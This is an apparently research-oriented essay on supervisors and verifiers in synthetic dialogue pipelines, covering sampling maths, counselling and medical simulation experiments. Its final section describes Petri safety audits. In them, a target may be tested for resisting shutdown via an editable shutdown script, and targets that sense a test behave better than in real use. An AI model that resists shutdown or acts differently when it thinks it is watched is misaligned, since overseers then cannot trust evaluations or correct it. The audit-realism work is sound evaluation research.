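If errors are independent, a ten-turn conversation has no flaws 11% of the time without a supervisor, 17% with the weaker supervisor and 60% with the stronger. Real errors are often not independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) planted wrong answers in models' histories and found that the models made more mistakes afterwards, although Qwen3 models with thinking enabled did not. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested 18 models on video questions they could answer in a single turn. In longer dialogues, their final accuracy was 75% when no earlier turn had been wrong and 35% when four or more had. Some of that gap arises because harder questions produce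 more wrong turns.

If 16% is the risk of a flaw in each turn when all earlier turns are clean, this kind of contagion does not lower the 17% figure. A flaw must occur before it can spread, so contagion only makes the other 83% of conversations worse. If 16% is instead the average over all turns, including those that follow a mistake, the flaws are concentrated in fewer conversations and more than 17% are clean.

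Allowing more attempts does not make approved turns more accurate. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that the chance of ending up with a correct answer is the chance that the verifier accepts any answer, multiplied by the share of accepted answers that are correct. More attempts raise only the chance of acceptance. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar prediction on 144 pairings of a solver model with a verifier model. The prediction matched the actual gains better with a limit of ten attempts than with three, as the theory implies. The tasks had known answers, unlike most dialogue.

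Requiring approval from two supervisors like the weaker one would reduce flawed turns from 16% to 13% if their errors were independent. But judges often share mistakes, as the Jais Team found. Iyengar examined eight judges' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of the answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. Replacing a single verdict with a majority vote over nine calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, but on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut it by a quarter.

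### When a style disappears

Suppose a generator writes blunt and gentle counsellors equally often, and the supervisor approves 60% of blunt turns and 90% of gentle ones. The share of blunt counsellors in the final dataset depends on how the pipeline assigns styles and what it does after a rejection.

| How the style is set | What follows a rejection | Blunt share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen afresh for each turn | Resample until approved | 40% |
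| Fixed for ten turns | Resample until approved | 50% |
| Fixed for ten turns | Up to three attempts per turn, then discard the conversation | 34% |
| Fixed for ten turns | Discard the conversation at once | 2% |

In the first row, the supervisor approves 30 blunt and 45 gentle turns out of every 100 drafts, so the approved turns are 40% blunt and 60% gentle. In the second, the styles stay balanced because every conversation is eventually completed, although the supervisor still selects among blunt turns. In the last row, a moderate preference on each turn removes nearly all the blunt counsellors, because a blunt conversation survives with probability 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, compared with 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, for a gentle one.

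Real conversations probably fall between keeping one style throughout and choosing a new style at each turn. A model tends to continue in the tone of the conversation so far, so if the supervisor approves a gentle opening, the next draft is more likely to be gentle too.

### Revision as a second process

Resampling can only select from what the generator already produces. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), a judge chose among 64 candidates for each turn, but the simulated users still did not behave as requested. If a behaviour appears in one draft in a thousand, only 6% of batches of 64 contain it.

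Revision can produce turns that the generator would never have drafted without comments. Let r(x|y) be the probability that the comments on a rejected draft y lead to x. If the pipeline accepts the first revision without another review, then

q(x) = p(x)a(x) + Σ p(y)(1 − a(y)) r(x|y)

The first term covers approved drafts, and the second covers rejected drafts after they are revised according to the comments. If the comments had no effect, r(x|y) would equal p(x) and the formula would become p(x)[a(x) + 1 − A]. *Importance Corrected Neural JKO Sampling* (2024) derives this simpler formula for the case where each rejected sample is replaced once with a fresh one.

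In the example of counsellors whose style can vary from turn to turn, the supervisor rejects 20 blunt drafts and 5 gentle ones out of every 100. If every revision is gentle, the data are 30% blunt, compared with 40% under resampling. If the supervisor's comments address some other fault and the revisions keep their tone, the data stay 50% blunt. The approval rate is 75% in all three cases, so it doesn't distinguish them.

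Revision doesn't always remove more flaws than resampling, either. In the error example with an 80% true rejection rate, 160 of the 192 rejected drafts are flawed. If revision keeps 90% of the 32 sound drafts sound, it must repair at least 78% of the flawed ones to match fresh drafts, 80% of which are sound. The first revisions in *VeriSim* fell far short of that. Resampling is a good choice if flaws are mostly random, but revising with comments has the advantage if the prompt itself causes them.

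Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, model what happens when every answer goes through repeated revision. If CL is the chance that a correct answer stays correct and CS the chance that a wrong one becomes correct, accuracy after round t is

Acc(t) = CL × Acc(t−1) + CS × [1 − Acc(t−1)]

and it approaches CS/(1 − CL + CS) whatever the starting point. With CL at 95% and CS at 30%, the limit is 86%, so a generator that starts at 70% improves and one that starts at 95% gets worse. The model fitted well in tests of eight language models, which revised their answers without outside feedback. A supervisor would protect the sound drafts that it approves from this damage, but not those that it wrongly rejects.

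### Rare cases and the CasualSynth theorem

*Simulate to Generalize* (2026), which trains agents on simulated software, breaks down 4,244 discarded runs. In 28% of them, the simulator timed out or ran out of attempts before any reply passed its checks.

Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *CasualSynth*, analyse mathematically how such discards leave fewer difficult cases in a dataset. Their system writes documents such as clinical notes, but the same reasoning applies to conversations written from a profile. The system first samples a "skeleton", a list of facts such as a patient's symptoms and blood pressure, from a causal model of the domain. A language model turns the skeleton into text, and a verifier extracts the facts and compares them with the originals. If any differ, the language model gets a list of the errors and tries again, up to ten times in total.

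Unusual skeletons fail more often because language models tend to replace unlikely facts with likely ones. For example, a model may turn a high earner who spends little into a big spender.

Let p_k(v) be the chance that attempt k succeeds on skeleton v after all earlier attempts have failed. The chance of success within K attempts is

φ_K(v) = 1 − [1 − p_1(v)] × … × [1 − p_K(v)]

In Cheng and colleagues' selection-bias proposition, a skeleton v's share of the finished data is proportional to P(v)φ_K(v), where P(v) is its intended share and φ_K(v) is the chance that it passes before its attempts run out. This is the resampling formula with φ_K(v) in place of the chance of approval. The proposition assumes only that the pipeline draws skeletons from P and drops those that use up their attempts. The finished data match the intended mix only if φ_K is the same for every skeleton.

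Cheng and colleagues' main test used a model of intensive-care monitoring with 37 variables. With Llama-3.1-70B as the writer, the first attempt succeeded on 82% of typical skeletons and 18% of atypical ones. The overall averages imply that about a quarter of the skeletons were atypical, although the paper elsewhere gives 6%. If a quarter is right, keeping only first-attempt successes would have reduced the atypical share to 7%, while allowing ten attempts kept it at 23%.

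Their theorem on iterative refinement gives conditions under which allowing K attempts never leaves the data further from the intended mix than allowing one. They measure this distance as the variance of φ_K divided by the square of its mean. Besides a regularity condition on the causal model, the theorem assumes that later attempts on a skeleton are at least as likely to succeed as earlier ones, and that the ratio φ_K/φ_1 is at least as large for harder skeletons as for easier ones.

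These assumptions do not guarantee the result. For example, two equally common skeletons could have first-attempt success rates of 58% and 60%. If the second attempt always succeeds for the first skeleton and succeeds 60% of the time for the other, their total success rates become 100% and 84%. Both assumptions hold, but the split of successes between the two skeletons has gone from 49 to 51 to 54 to 46. The theorem holds if the assumptions also say that harder skeletons can catch up with easier ones but not overtake them, as in the experiment, where 88% of atypical skeletons and 99% of typical ones had succeeded after ten attempts.

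The theorem also doesn't show that comments are necessary, because plain retries reduce the bias too. With an 18% chance of success on each independent attempt, at least one of ten would succeed 86% of the time, close to the 88% measured with feedback. However, plain retries would do worse than 86% if some atypical skeletons were harder than others. The success rate with feedback was further above the rate calculated for plain retries after three attempts (55% against 45%), and with the smaller Llama-3-8B after ten (58% against 40%). The comments therefore probably helped, but measuring how much would require a run with ten attempts and no comments.

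Cheng and colleagues write that their results verify the assumption about later attempts, but the results are averages, which can't show that the assumption holds for each skeleton. On atypical skeletons, the 70B model's success rate per attempt rose from 18% on the first to about 26% on the second and third, then fell to about 21% and finally 16%. The fall may just mean that the hardest skeletons were left.

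They also found that a stricter verifier could make the data worse. Raising the threshold for free-text facts from 0.85 to 0.95 reduced the share of sound passages it approved from 96% to 78%. Accuracy in the finished data fell from 99.1% to 94.3%, a drop they attribute to unnecessary rewrites.

### The number of model calls

Without a cap on attempts, the number of attempts per turn follows a geometric distribution, as *Privacy-Aware Rejection Sampling* (2021) notes. The average turn therefore takes 1/A attempts, or 2/A calls at two calls per attempt. In the error example, the weaker supervisor needs 2.18 calls per turn and the stronger one 2.48. The stronger supervisor thus reduces flawed turns from 16% to 5% with only 14% more calls, which raises the cost by no more than 14% if it costs no more per call.

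With a cap of N attempts, each attempt takes place only if all the earlier ones failed. The expected number of calls is

2[1 + (1 − A) + … + (1 − A)^(N−1)] = 2[1 − (1 − A)^N] / A

At a 50% approval rate, a turn takes four calls on average without a cap. A cap of three attempts reduces the average to 3.5 calls and leaves 12.5% of turns without an approved draft. With revision, the approval rate can change from one attempt to the next, so the average number of calls without a cap becomes 2[1 + (1 − A₁) + (1 − A₁)(1 − A₂) + …], where Aₖ is the approval rate on attempt k.

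*Uniform Race* (2026) proves that, for a given prompt, the mix of approved drafts is the same whatever the cap. The cap does change the mix across prompts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that a larger sampling budget lets more answers to hard problems pass, and that these answers are more likely to be wrong despite passing. A higher cap therefore keeps more of the difficult cases but can raise the error rate among approved drafts.

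When prompts vary in difficulty, estimates based on the average approval rate can badly underestimate the number of calls needed. If the supervisor approves 90% of drafts for half the prompts and 10% for the rest, the average approval rate is 50%, which suggests four calls per turn, but the true average is about 11. Iyengar gives a real example of uneven difficulty in which Llama-3-8B solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

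Discarding whole conversations takes even more calls. With ten supervised turns and the 60% approval rate for blunt counsellors, resampling takes about 33 calls per finished conversation. If one rejection discards the whole conversation, each finished one takes about 820 calls. A builder who noticed that blunt counsellors were missing could restore them by generating more conversations, but changing the rule would take far less compute.

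### Strong selection on an imperfect score

When a pipeline keeps the highest-scoring of several drafts, a draft can win because it is good or because its score is too high. With more drafts to choose from, the winner's score is more likely to contain an unusually large error in its favour.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Their scores, which also reward an irrelevant feature, are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The scores rank the first two outputs correctly but put the worst one on top. If that output makes up one draft in a hundred, a supervisor that reads one draft at a time will seldom see it. A batch of 64 drafts will contain it 47% of the time, and a supervisor that picks the highest-scoring draft will then choose it.

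Not every error is harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that if a score is too high by the same amount for every output, the right output still ranks first. Errors do damage if they favour something that selection can exploit. The same paper describes a case where a changed prompt raised a score for a model's explanations from 23% to 80% by imitating the expected wording, while the model became no more precise at identifying defects.

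How often this happens depends on the errors at the very top of the scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write Q(u) for the average true quality of drafts at score quantile u, where u = 0.99 means a score higher than 99% of drafts. The average quality of the best of N drafts is then

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du

When a supervisor picks the highest-scoring of N drafts, with N = 64, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. A fault confined to that 1% can therefore spoil the result without noticeably affecting the score's average accuracy. Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are independent of quality and follow a bell curve, quality keeps improving as N grows. If extreme errors are common enough, quality eventually falls to that of a random draft. It can fall even lower if the score is least reliable on bad drafts.

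An analysis of public data covering 65 combinations of a task and a scoring model found that the outputs scored in the top eighth were worse than average in only six, all in code generation. One scoring model did best when choosing between two programs, and its accuracy was 5.9 percentage points lower when choosing among 32. Over-optimisation was rare in this data, but none of the tasks resembled counselling or small talk, where quality is harder to define.

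A supervisor that approves most drafts can skew the data much less than one that picks the best of many. If it approves a fraction A of drafts and has the rest resampled, the share of any kind of turn can grow by a factor of at most 1/A, which is 1.09 at 92% approval. Choosing the best of 64 drafts can increase that share by a factor of almost 64. Revision has no such limit, because the supervisor's comments can introduce phrases that the generator never used, but it still affects only the turns that the supervisor rejects.

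Keeping a revision only when it scores higher than the original also creates a form of winner's curse. Suppose a revision is truly one point worse, and the measured difference has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The pipeline will keep 16% of such revisions, and these will appear half a point better than the originals on average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied this effect in models that rewrote their own instructions and kept changes that scored better on a small test. The final score exceeded true accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 items not used for selection removed the average bias in the measured gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

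## Experiments with the supervisor switched on and off

When two sets of conversations are generated in the same way except that only one has a supervisor, any systematic difference between them comes from the supervisor. It is harder to tell whether the difference is an improvement, because in several of these experiments the grader applies the supervisor's criteria, and in one the supervisor also does the grading.

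### A counselling supervisor with a clinical rubric

Kim and colleagues built a supervisor for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change instead of pressing them. Using criteria from MITI-4, a rubric for grading such sessions, the supervisor rates the counsellor from 1 to 5 on empathy, partnership with the client, cultivating change talk (getting clients to voice their reasons for changing) and softening sustain talk (not dwelling on their reasons for staying the same). It also counts ten kinds of behaviour, including questions, affirmations, attempts to persuade and reflections (rephrasing what the client said).

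The thresholds come from 259 real counselling sessions, 155 labelled high quality and 104 low quality. If a draft falls short on a criterion, the supervisor returns a prewritten comment for it. One such comment is that the reply relies too heavily on questions and the counsellor should replace at least one with a statement.

Before the experiment, Kim and colleagues had the supervisor grade the real sessions. It rated the good ones much higher, such as 3.69 against 2.11 for partnership, and counted about ten times as many confrontations in the poor ones. A clinician on the team also graded 50 sessions, and the rank correlation with the supervisor's grades was 0.77 for partnership and 0.80 for the number of questions, but only 0.21 for the share of reflections that added meaning.

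This is good evidence that the supervisor can grade a whole session, but in the loop it judges one reply from a window of four turns, while the real sessions averaged 42 turns. The supervisor also separated good answers from bad ones in a set of single-turn counselling exchanges. In the loop, though, it mostly has to rank two polite replies from a language model, which is much harder than telling a collaborative counsellor from one who argues with the client.

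In the first version of the experiment, from January 2026, GPT-4o-mini played the counsellor, and a simulated client had emotions, beliefs and symptoms extracted from one of the real sessions. Both speakers received the first third of that session and continued it for up to 20 turns. Kim and colleagues generated 255 conversations without the supervisor and 255 with it, allowing one revision per turn.

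| Measure | Without supervisor | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership (1–5) | 4.65 | 4.91 |
| Empathy (1–5) | 4.89 | 4.93 |
| Softening sustain talk (1–5) | 4.08 | 4.20 |
| Cultivating change talk (1–5) | 4.14 | 3.91 |
| Attempts to seek collaboration, per turn | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Reflections, per turn | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Questions, per turn | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Ratio of reflections to questions, averaged over conversations | 1.0 | 5.3 |

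The supervised counsellor sought collaboration almost 50% more often than the unsupervised one and scored higher on partnership. It also asked only a third as many questions, the largest effect in the experiment, and did less to cultivate change talk. The rubric combines the ratings for change talk and sustain talk into one technical score. That score barely moved (4.11 to 4.06) because the gain on sustain talk offset about half of the loss on change talk, so a builder who read only the technical score would have missed both changes.

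Kim and colleagues count the higher ratio of reflections to questions among the main gains. The ratio rose because the counsellor asked fewer questions, not because it reflected more. The high-quality human sessions averaged 0.88, a ratio the unsupervised counsellor already reached and the supervised one far exceeded. Counsellors in those human sessions asked about 11 questions per session, compared with 7 in the low-quality sessions. If the high-quality sessions were of average length, their counsellors asked roughly one question every two turns. The unsupervised model asked more than that, and the supervised one about half as many.

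The prewritten comments probably explain the overshoot. All eight require the revision to be no longer than the original. Three also forbid new questions, and only one, used when the counsellor reflects too much, calls for a question. The comment about empathy gives an example in which a sympathetic statement replaces a question. A reply can therefore lose its question even when the supervisor objected to something else, because the counsellor has to add the missing warmth or partnership without making the reply longer.

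### How far to trust the result

The supervisor that required these changes also produced every score in the table. If it overvalues certain phrases, the counsellor will learn to use them and the scores will rise. For example, the comment on partnership recommends words like "we" and "together", and a grader with the same preference will give higher partnership scores to replies that contain them. The gains in partnership and collaboration are therefore weak evidence of better counselling. The losses are more credible, because any grader can easily recognise a question, and the rating for change talk fell even though the supervisor's own criteria favoured it.

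A clinician who co-authored the paper also compared 48 randomly chosen replies before and after revision. The revision was better in 30 cases, worse in 10 and not substantially different in 8. A split of 30 to 10 is unlikely to be luck, but about one revision in five made the reply worse. In one of these cases, a client felt motivated to track their blood glucose. The first draft asked what changes they were considering. The revision praised their commitment and offered to explore the options together, so the client no longer had a reason to name any changes.

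The rating scale described the replies as "original" and "revised", so the clinician apparently knew which was which. Kim and colleagues later recruited 60 mental health professionals from outside the team to rate replies blind, which guards better against both problems.

The study also tested whether more rounds of revision would help. A conversation passed if its scores were above a lenient threshold, two standard deviations below the average for high-quality human sessions. Without the supervisor 69% passed, and with one revision per turn 77% did. Second, third and fourth rounds raised this to 84%, 87% and 88%. Only failed conversations went through another round, so the pass rate could not fall. Of the 58 conversations that failed the first round, 17 passed after the second, followed by 7 of the remaining 41 after the third and 3 of the remaining 34 after the fourth. Some of these may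 have passed because the supervisor happened to be more lenient when grading them again.

Kim and colleagues had the impression, from reading examples rather than from a measurement, that the first revision usually fixed a clear fault, while later ones made the phrasing more generic. They warn that too much supervision can make a counsellor's replies more alike.

A revised experiment published in October 2026 added a third setting, in which a generic judge replaced the one with the clinical rubric. Each setting had 259 conversations. The generic judge flagged 0.39% of replies for revision, compared with 32.67% for the clinical judge, which suggests that adding a supervisor to a pipeline guarantees very little by itself.

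In the January experiment, the counsellor asked about one fewer question every two turns when the supervisor was on. If the supervisor rejected a third of replies there too, its revisions can't explain the whole drop unless many of them removed more than one question. The generator probably also imitated its own revised replies from earlier in the conversation.

The revised experiment covered five counsellor models. With the supervisor on, the rating for change talk fell for three of them, stayed flat for one and rose for GPT-6-Sol, a recent OpenAI model. GPT-6-Sol still asked half as many questions with the supervisor on, 0.235 per turn instead of 0.470. A better model can apparently encourage a client to talk about change while asking fewer questions, so the damage from a supervisor's bias depends partly on the generator.

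### Two supervisors with opposite advice

*Using Llama-3 to Refine Psychotherapy in Silico* (Witte, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment in which the overlap between supervisor and grader is less obvious. Llama 3.1 played a therapist, a client and an expert who commented after each of six sessions, so the therapist could use the comments only in the next session. The client rated its satisfaction from 0 to 100, starting at 30. Over five runs, satisfaction rose more with the expert's comments than with no comments or with vague ones, such as a suggestion to pay closer attention to the client's needs.

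The vague comments are a useful control because they rule out the possibility that any feedback would have raised the rating. But the expert was instructed to check for actionable advice, understanding and clear goals, and the client was instructed to consider the same three things when choosing a rating, so the expert was in effect helping the therapist meet the client's criteria. The experiment shows that specific comments can steer a generator towards a given standard, but not whether a real client would benefit.

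The standard is open to dispute. Witte and colleagues reward a therapist for giving actionable advice, while the supervisor built by Kim and colleagues treats advice as a fault unless the counsellor has the client's permission. Each team found that supervision improved the therapist by its own standard. A dataset made with the first supervisor would contain many more suggestions than one made with the second.

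The experiments also differ in how much room the counsellor had to improve. *First, Do No Harm* (2025) tested a simulated novice counsellor that, without feedback, scored below a stronger counsellor model on all six measures of quality. Feedback from a supervisor running on Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, raised all six scores, and a version of the supervisor trained for the job raised them further. The unsupervised counsellor in the January experiment already scored 4.89 out of 5 for empathy. When a generator starts that close to the maximum, the scale can record only a small improvement, and a supervisor can easily do more harm than that.

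### A supervisor that looks for repetition

Chu and colleagues regenerated 290 dialogues among the 25 simulated villagers. Their supervisor checks for repetition, contradictions and invented facts, and they compared the supervised dialogues with the originals and with the best-of-three version. They ran the experiment in 2024 on GPT-3.5-turbo, so the error rates are out of date, but it remains one of the few on/off tests to measure variety.

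| Measure | Original | Best of three | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic distance (higher is more varied) | 0.234 | 0.274 | 0.311 |
| Share of three-word sequences that are distinct | 72.6% | 71.8% | 77.3% |
| Dialogues with factual errors | 24.5% | 25.5% | 19.0% |
| Dialogues with inconsistencies | 37.2% | 39.7% | 32.4% |
| Turns per dialogue | 9.6 | 15.5 | 10.3 |
| Words per turn | 25.4 | 29.3 | 42.5 |

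The supervised dialogues were the most varied and had the fewest errors. The number of dialogues that mentioned "collaboration", the word that had spread through the whole village, fell by up to 44%. Picking the best of three drafts increased semantic distance but did not improve the error rates.

Length could distort these comparisons, but it probably doesn't explain the gains. Longer texts normally repeat more phrases, so a smaller share of their word sequences is distinct. The supervised dialogues had about 80% more words than the originals, yet a larger share of their word sequences was distinct. They were also almost as long as the best-of-three dialogues, at roughly 440 words compared with 450, so both had similar opportunities for mistakes even though the number of turns differed.

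As a side effect, the supervised villagers used 67% more words each time they spoke. Chu and colleagues see this as a sign that each turn conveys more information. But neighbours chatting don't usually speak in paragraphs, and none of the measures in the table would give a lower score to dialogue that reads like an essay.

GPT-4 graded the errors, and two people graded the last tenth of the dialogues, where errors were most common. On a ten-point scale for factual accuracy, GPT-4's score rose from 8.34 for the original dialogues to 8.96 for the supervised ones, and the human score rose from 6.90 to 8.57. For consistency, GPT-4's score rose from 7.41 to 8.18 and the human score from 5.00 to 6.14. GPT-4 gave higher scores throughout, but the people saw a larger improvement on both measures. There were only 29 dialogues, though, and the graders agreed only moderately.

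Chu and colleagues' grader also shares a component with the supervisor, since both use the same retrieval method to find earlier dialogues that a new one might contradict. If the method misses a contradiction, the supervisor lets it through and the grader is unlikely to detect it.

Chu and colleagues also labelled 50 lines by hand and ran them through the first two stages. The supervisor flagged 88.0% of the flawed lines (its true rejection rate), and 64.7% of its flags were correct. The only counts that fit both percentages are 22 flags among 25 flawed lines and 12 among 25 sound ones, so its true approval rate was only 52%. They do not consider the false alarms serious, since each new draft goes through the same review. But a supervisor that sends back about half of all sound lines has a great deal of influence over how every speaker talks, which may be why the turns got so long.

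A difference in prompts also complicates the comparison with the original dialogues. The generator's prompts normally include the speaker's memories, but the scores reported alongside the human ratings match those of a version without them. With the memories included, GPT-4 found factual errors in 8 of the last 29 supervised dialogues and 9 of the originals, and inconsistencies in 13 and 16 respectively. Without them, it found factual errors in 5 of 28 supervised dialogues and inconsistencies in 10. The shorter prompt may therefore have prevented more errors in these dialogues than the supervisor did. Chu and colleagues would have to run the shorter prompt without the supervisor to find out. The evidence for a gain in variety is stronger, because semantic distance in the supervised dialogues was about 0.30 with or without the memories, compared with 0.21 in the originals.

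### Why one narrowed the talk and the other widened it

The counselling supervisor judges every reply against the same idea of a good counsellor, so its revisions make replies more alike, whoever the client is. The village supervisor compares each line with what the villagers have already said and rejects lines that are too similar, so the more common a phrase becomes, the less likely it is to be approved. The alternating prompts that Chu and colleagues used also encouraged new wording, whereas the counsellor was told to change only what the comment mentioned.

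This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments can't prove it. They used different generators for different kinds of conversation, and Kim and colleagues counted counselling behaviours, while Chu and colleagues measured variation in wording and meaning. The supervised counsellor could have varied its wording more while asking fewer questions, and the villagers might have dropped some kinds of remark altogether. A direct test would compare different criteria in the same pipeline.

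*EMSDialog* (Ge, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026) came close to this. Its pipeline turns ambulance crews' reports into conversations between the crew, the patient and any bystanders. Three checkers review whole dialogues rather than single turns. A fact checker compares medical terms in the dialogue with those in the report. A topic checker requires subjects to follow an approved order, for instance the patient's main complaint before the physical examination. A style checker, the only one that runs on a language model, uses an expert's rubric and examples of real crews talking.

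| Checker in use | Factual precision | Utterances grounded in the report | Logical structure (1–5) | Overlap between dialogues (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 94.3% | 92.9% | – | – |
| Topics only | – | 81.1% | 4.57 | – |
| Style only | 89.9% | – | – | 56.6% |
| All three | 93.7% | 92.8% | 4.55 | 53.1% |

Each checker mainly improved what it checked. The topic checker produced well-ordered dialogues, but they were the least faithful to the reports and ranked lowest overall. The fact checker had an advantage on precision partly because Ge and colleagues measured precision with the same software that the checker uses to extract medical terms. The fact checker also did well on grounding, which is a better test because separate language models judged it.

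The style checker complicates the explanation, though. It applies a fixed rubric, as the counselling supervisor does, yet Ge and colleagues found that it contributed the most to variety. The content of the rubric may explain the difference. Their generator tended to label a patient "combative" when a real patient would shout or resist, and to have a medic announce that the patient was oriented when a real medic would ask the patient where they were. Fixing these faults replaces a stock label with specific behaviour, which can differ from one patient to the next. A fixed rubric doesn't always narrow a conversation, but it does when it discourages something that speakers often need to do, such as ask questions.

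Rules in the generator's prompt can also make dialogues more alike, even without a supervisor. When Ge and colleagues added professional rules to a plain prompt and used no checkers, the overlap between dialogues rose from 40% to 66%. A builder who moves criteria from the supervisor into the generator's prompt to reduce revisions may therefore still lose variety.

In a sample of 43 cases, only 77% of the style checker's criticisms identified a real violation and cited the correct rule. For example, it criticised one crew member for reporting vital signs, although the rubric explicitly assigns that job to them. The refiner, which uses these comments to rewrite the dialogue, cannot distinguish invalid criticisms from valid ones.

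### Supervisors that check facts

The clearest gains come from supervisors with something definite to check. Mansouri and colleagues ran their simulated patients with no supervisor, with one that relied on its prompt, and with the full version, which also uses the medical index. The rate of invented symptoms fell from 24.2% to 17.8% and then 6.7%, while average realism fell slightly, from 4.18 to 4.11 and then 4.05 out of 5.

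This experiment avoids some of the weaknesses of the others. The grader was Claude Opus 4.5, a different model from the supervisor, and its verdicts on truthfulness agreed closely with those of a physician and a nurse on 300 conversations. The generator and supervisor both ran on Llama 3.1, so they could have shared blind spots. But the supervisor found 90% of the fabrications among 200 expert-labelled claims, and the results hardly changed when Mansouri and colleagues ran both roles on a Qwen model instead.

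The size of the improvement is less certain than the direction. Mansouri and colleagues describe the 24.2% as a share of the patient's responses, but their human evaluation implies that the 6.7% is a share of conversations. A conversation contains many responses, so it is more likely than a single response to include an invention. If the units differ, the improvement is larger than the two percentages suggest.

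Nearly two thirds of the reduction came between the second and third versions, so the index mattered more than the presence of a supervisor, much as the clinical rubric did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. In both experiments, a model that reviewed drafts without a detailed reference missed most of the problems that a model with one would have caught.

Better information can also help the generator avoid errors. *MedDialogRubrics* (2026) added two improvements to a simulated patient, one after the other. With ordinary prompting, the patient's hallucination rate was 12.9%. Requiring it to answer from a list of short factual statements about the patient reduced the rate to 7.6%, and adding a feedback loop reduced it to 4.9%. The list removed more errors than the loop, which removed about a third of those that remained. This comparison depends on the order, since a loop added first might have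 caught some of the errors that the list prevented.

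## Supervised turns in simulated safety audits

Petri uses synthetic conversations to test whether a model misbehaves when it has the chance. The model under test is called the target. Another model, the auditor, writes everything the target reads: the system prompt (standing instructions at the start of the conversation), the user's messages, and the results of any tools the target uses. The auditor works from a seed instruction, a short description of the scenario and the behaviour to look for. Afterwards, a judge reads the transcript. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the judge scores each trait from 1 to 10 and rates the audit itself, including how plausible the scenario was.

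Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It later handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep the tool independent of any AI company.

An audit is informative only if the target would behave the same way in real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that Petri's auditor, without enough guidance, could invent suspiciously convenient tools, return obviously fake results and write unlike a real user. A target that notices even one of these signs may conclude that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave better than it otherwise would for the rest of the audit. Even in their more realistic version of Petri, Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it reasoned before answering.

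### How the realism approver works

Petri's supervisor, the realism approver, reviews only what the auditor writes, never the target's replies. Meridian Labs' *Approvals* gives the procedure:

1. The auditor prepares a user message, a tool result or a system prompt, and the approver intercepts it before it reaches the target.
2. The approver reads this draft along with the target's conversation so far, the tools available to the target, and the seed instruction.
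3. It scores the draft from 0 to 1, according to whether the draft would reveal the test to a sophisticated target, given what the seed requires.
4. A draft that scores at least 0.6 goes through. Users can change this threshold.
5. If the score is lower, the approver rejects the draft and tells the auditor what gave the test away and how to fix it. The auditor then tries again.
6. If the approver fails to return a valid score, for instance because software can't parse its answer, the draft goes through.

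Common signs that a scenario is simulated include placeholder names, suspiciously round numbers and text without the incidental details of real documents. In an invented example, the auditor drafts a tool result showing an invoice from Acme Corp for exactly $100,000. The approver rejects it, and the revised invoice has a less generic supplier name, a total of $97,412.60, a purchase order number and a line about late fees.

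Approval by default keeps a formatting error from stopping the audit, but it also lets unjudged drafts through. To find the residual error rate, a builder should count these drafts separately from those that scored 0.6.

In Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the approver is off by default. If the user enables it without choosing a model, the auditor's own model does the scoring, so the approver may miss the same problems the auditor does.

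### Cues that the scenario needs

Some of the details that make an audit look like a test are necessary to it. In one Petri scenario, the target is told that a newer model is about to replace it and is given a shutdown script that it can edit. These details might reasonably make the target suspicious, but without them the audit couldn't measure whether the target resists shutdown.

Souly and colleagues distinguish these task-driven cues from environment-driven ones, such as a user who behaves implausibly or tool results that contradict each other. An auditor can avoid environment-driven cues without changing the purpose of the test. Task-driven cues may be unavoidable, but they do less damage if the same situation would also look suspicious in real use, because the target would then react similarly there and in the test.

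The approver receives the seed so that it can leave the necessary cues alone. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) acknowledges that the boundary is sometimes unclear and that the approver can be too strict or too lenient.

Real conversations can also look like tests. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, asked Sonnet 4.5 to rate transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real), and it confidently labelled some genuine coding sessions as tests. The approver also gives absolute scores, so it may be rejecting messages that real people would send. Running it on real messages would show how often it approves them.

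### The January 2026 test

Anthropic tested the approver, which it calls a realism classifier, on ten targets. Two models, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, took turns as auditor, and three models judged every transcript. Anthropic also rewrote many scenarios by hand. It added specific names and background, removed lines saying that nobody was watching, and made opportunities for misconduct subtler and placed them later.

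| Change to Petri | Median relative drop in evaluation awareness, Claude models |
|---|---|
| Rewritten scenarios | 21.7% |
| Realism classifier | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

If each change removed the same share of awareness with or without the other, the two together would have reduced it by about 51% (1 − 0.783 × 0.628). The actual reduction was 47.3%. Medians don't combine exactly, but the two figures are close enough to suggest that neither change made the other redundant.

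These are relative drops, so a model that mentioned a test in 40% of audits would still do so in about 21% with both changes. They count only what the targets said or wrote in their reasoning. Anthropic had improved the scenarios by repeatedly checking them against this same measure, and it had no concrete evidence of how much unspoken awareness fell.

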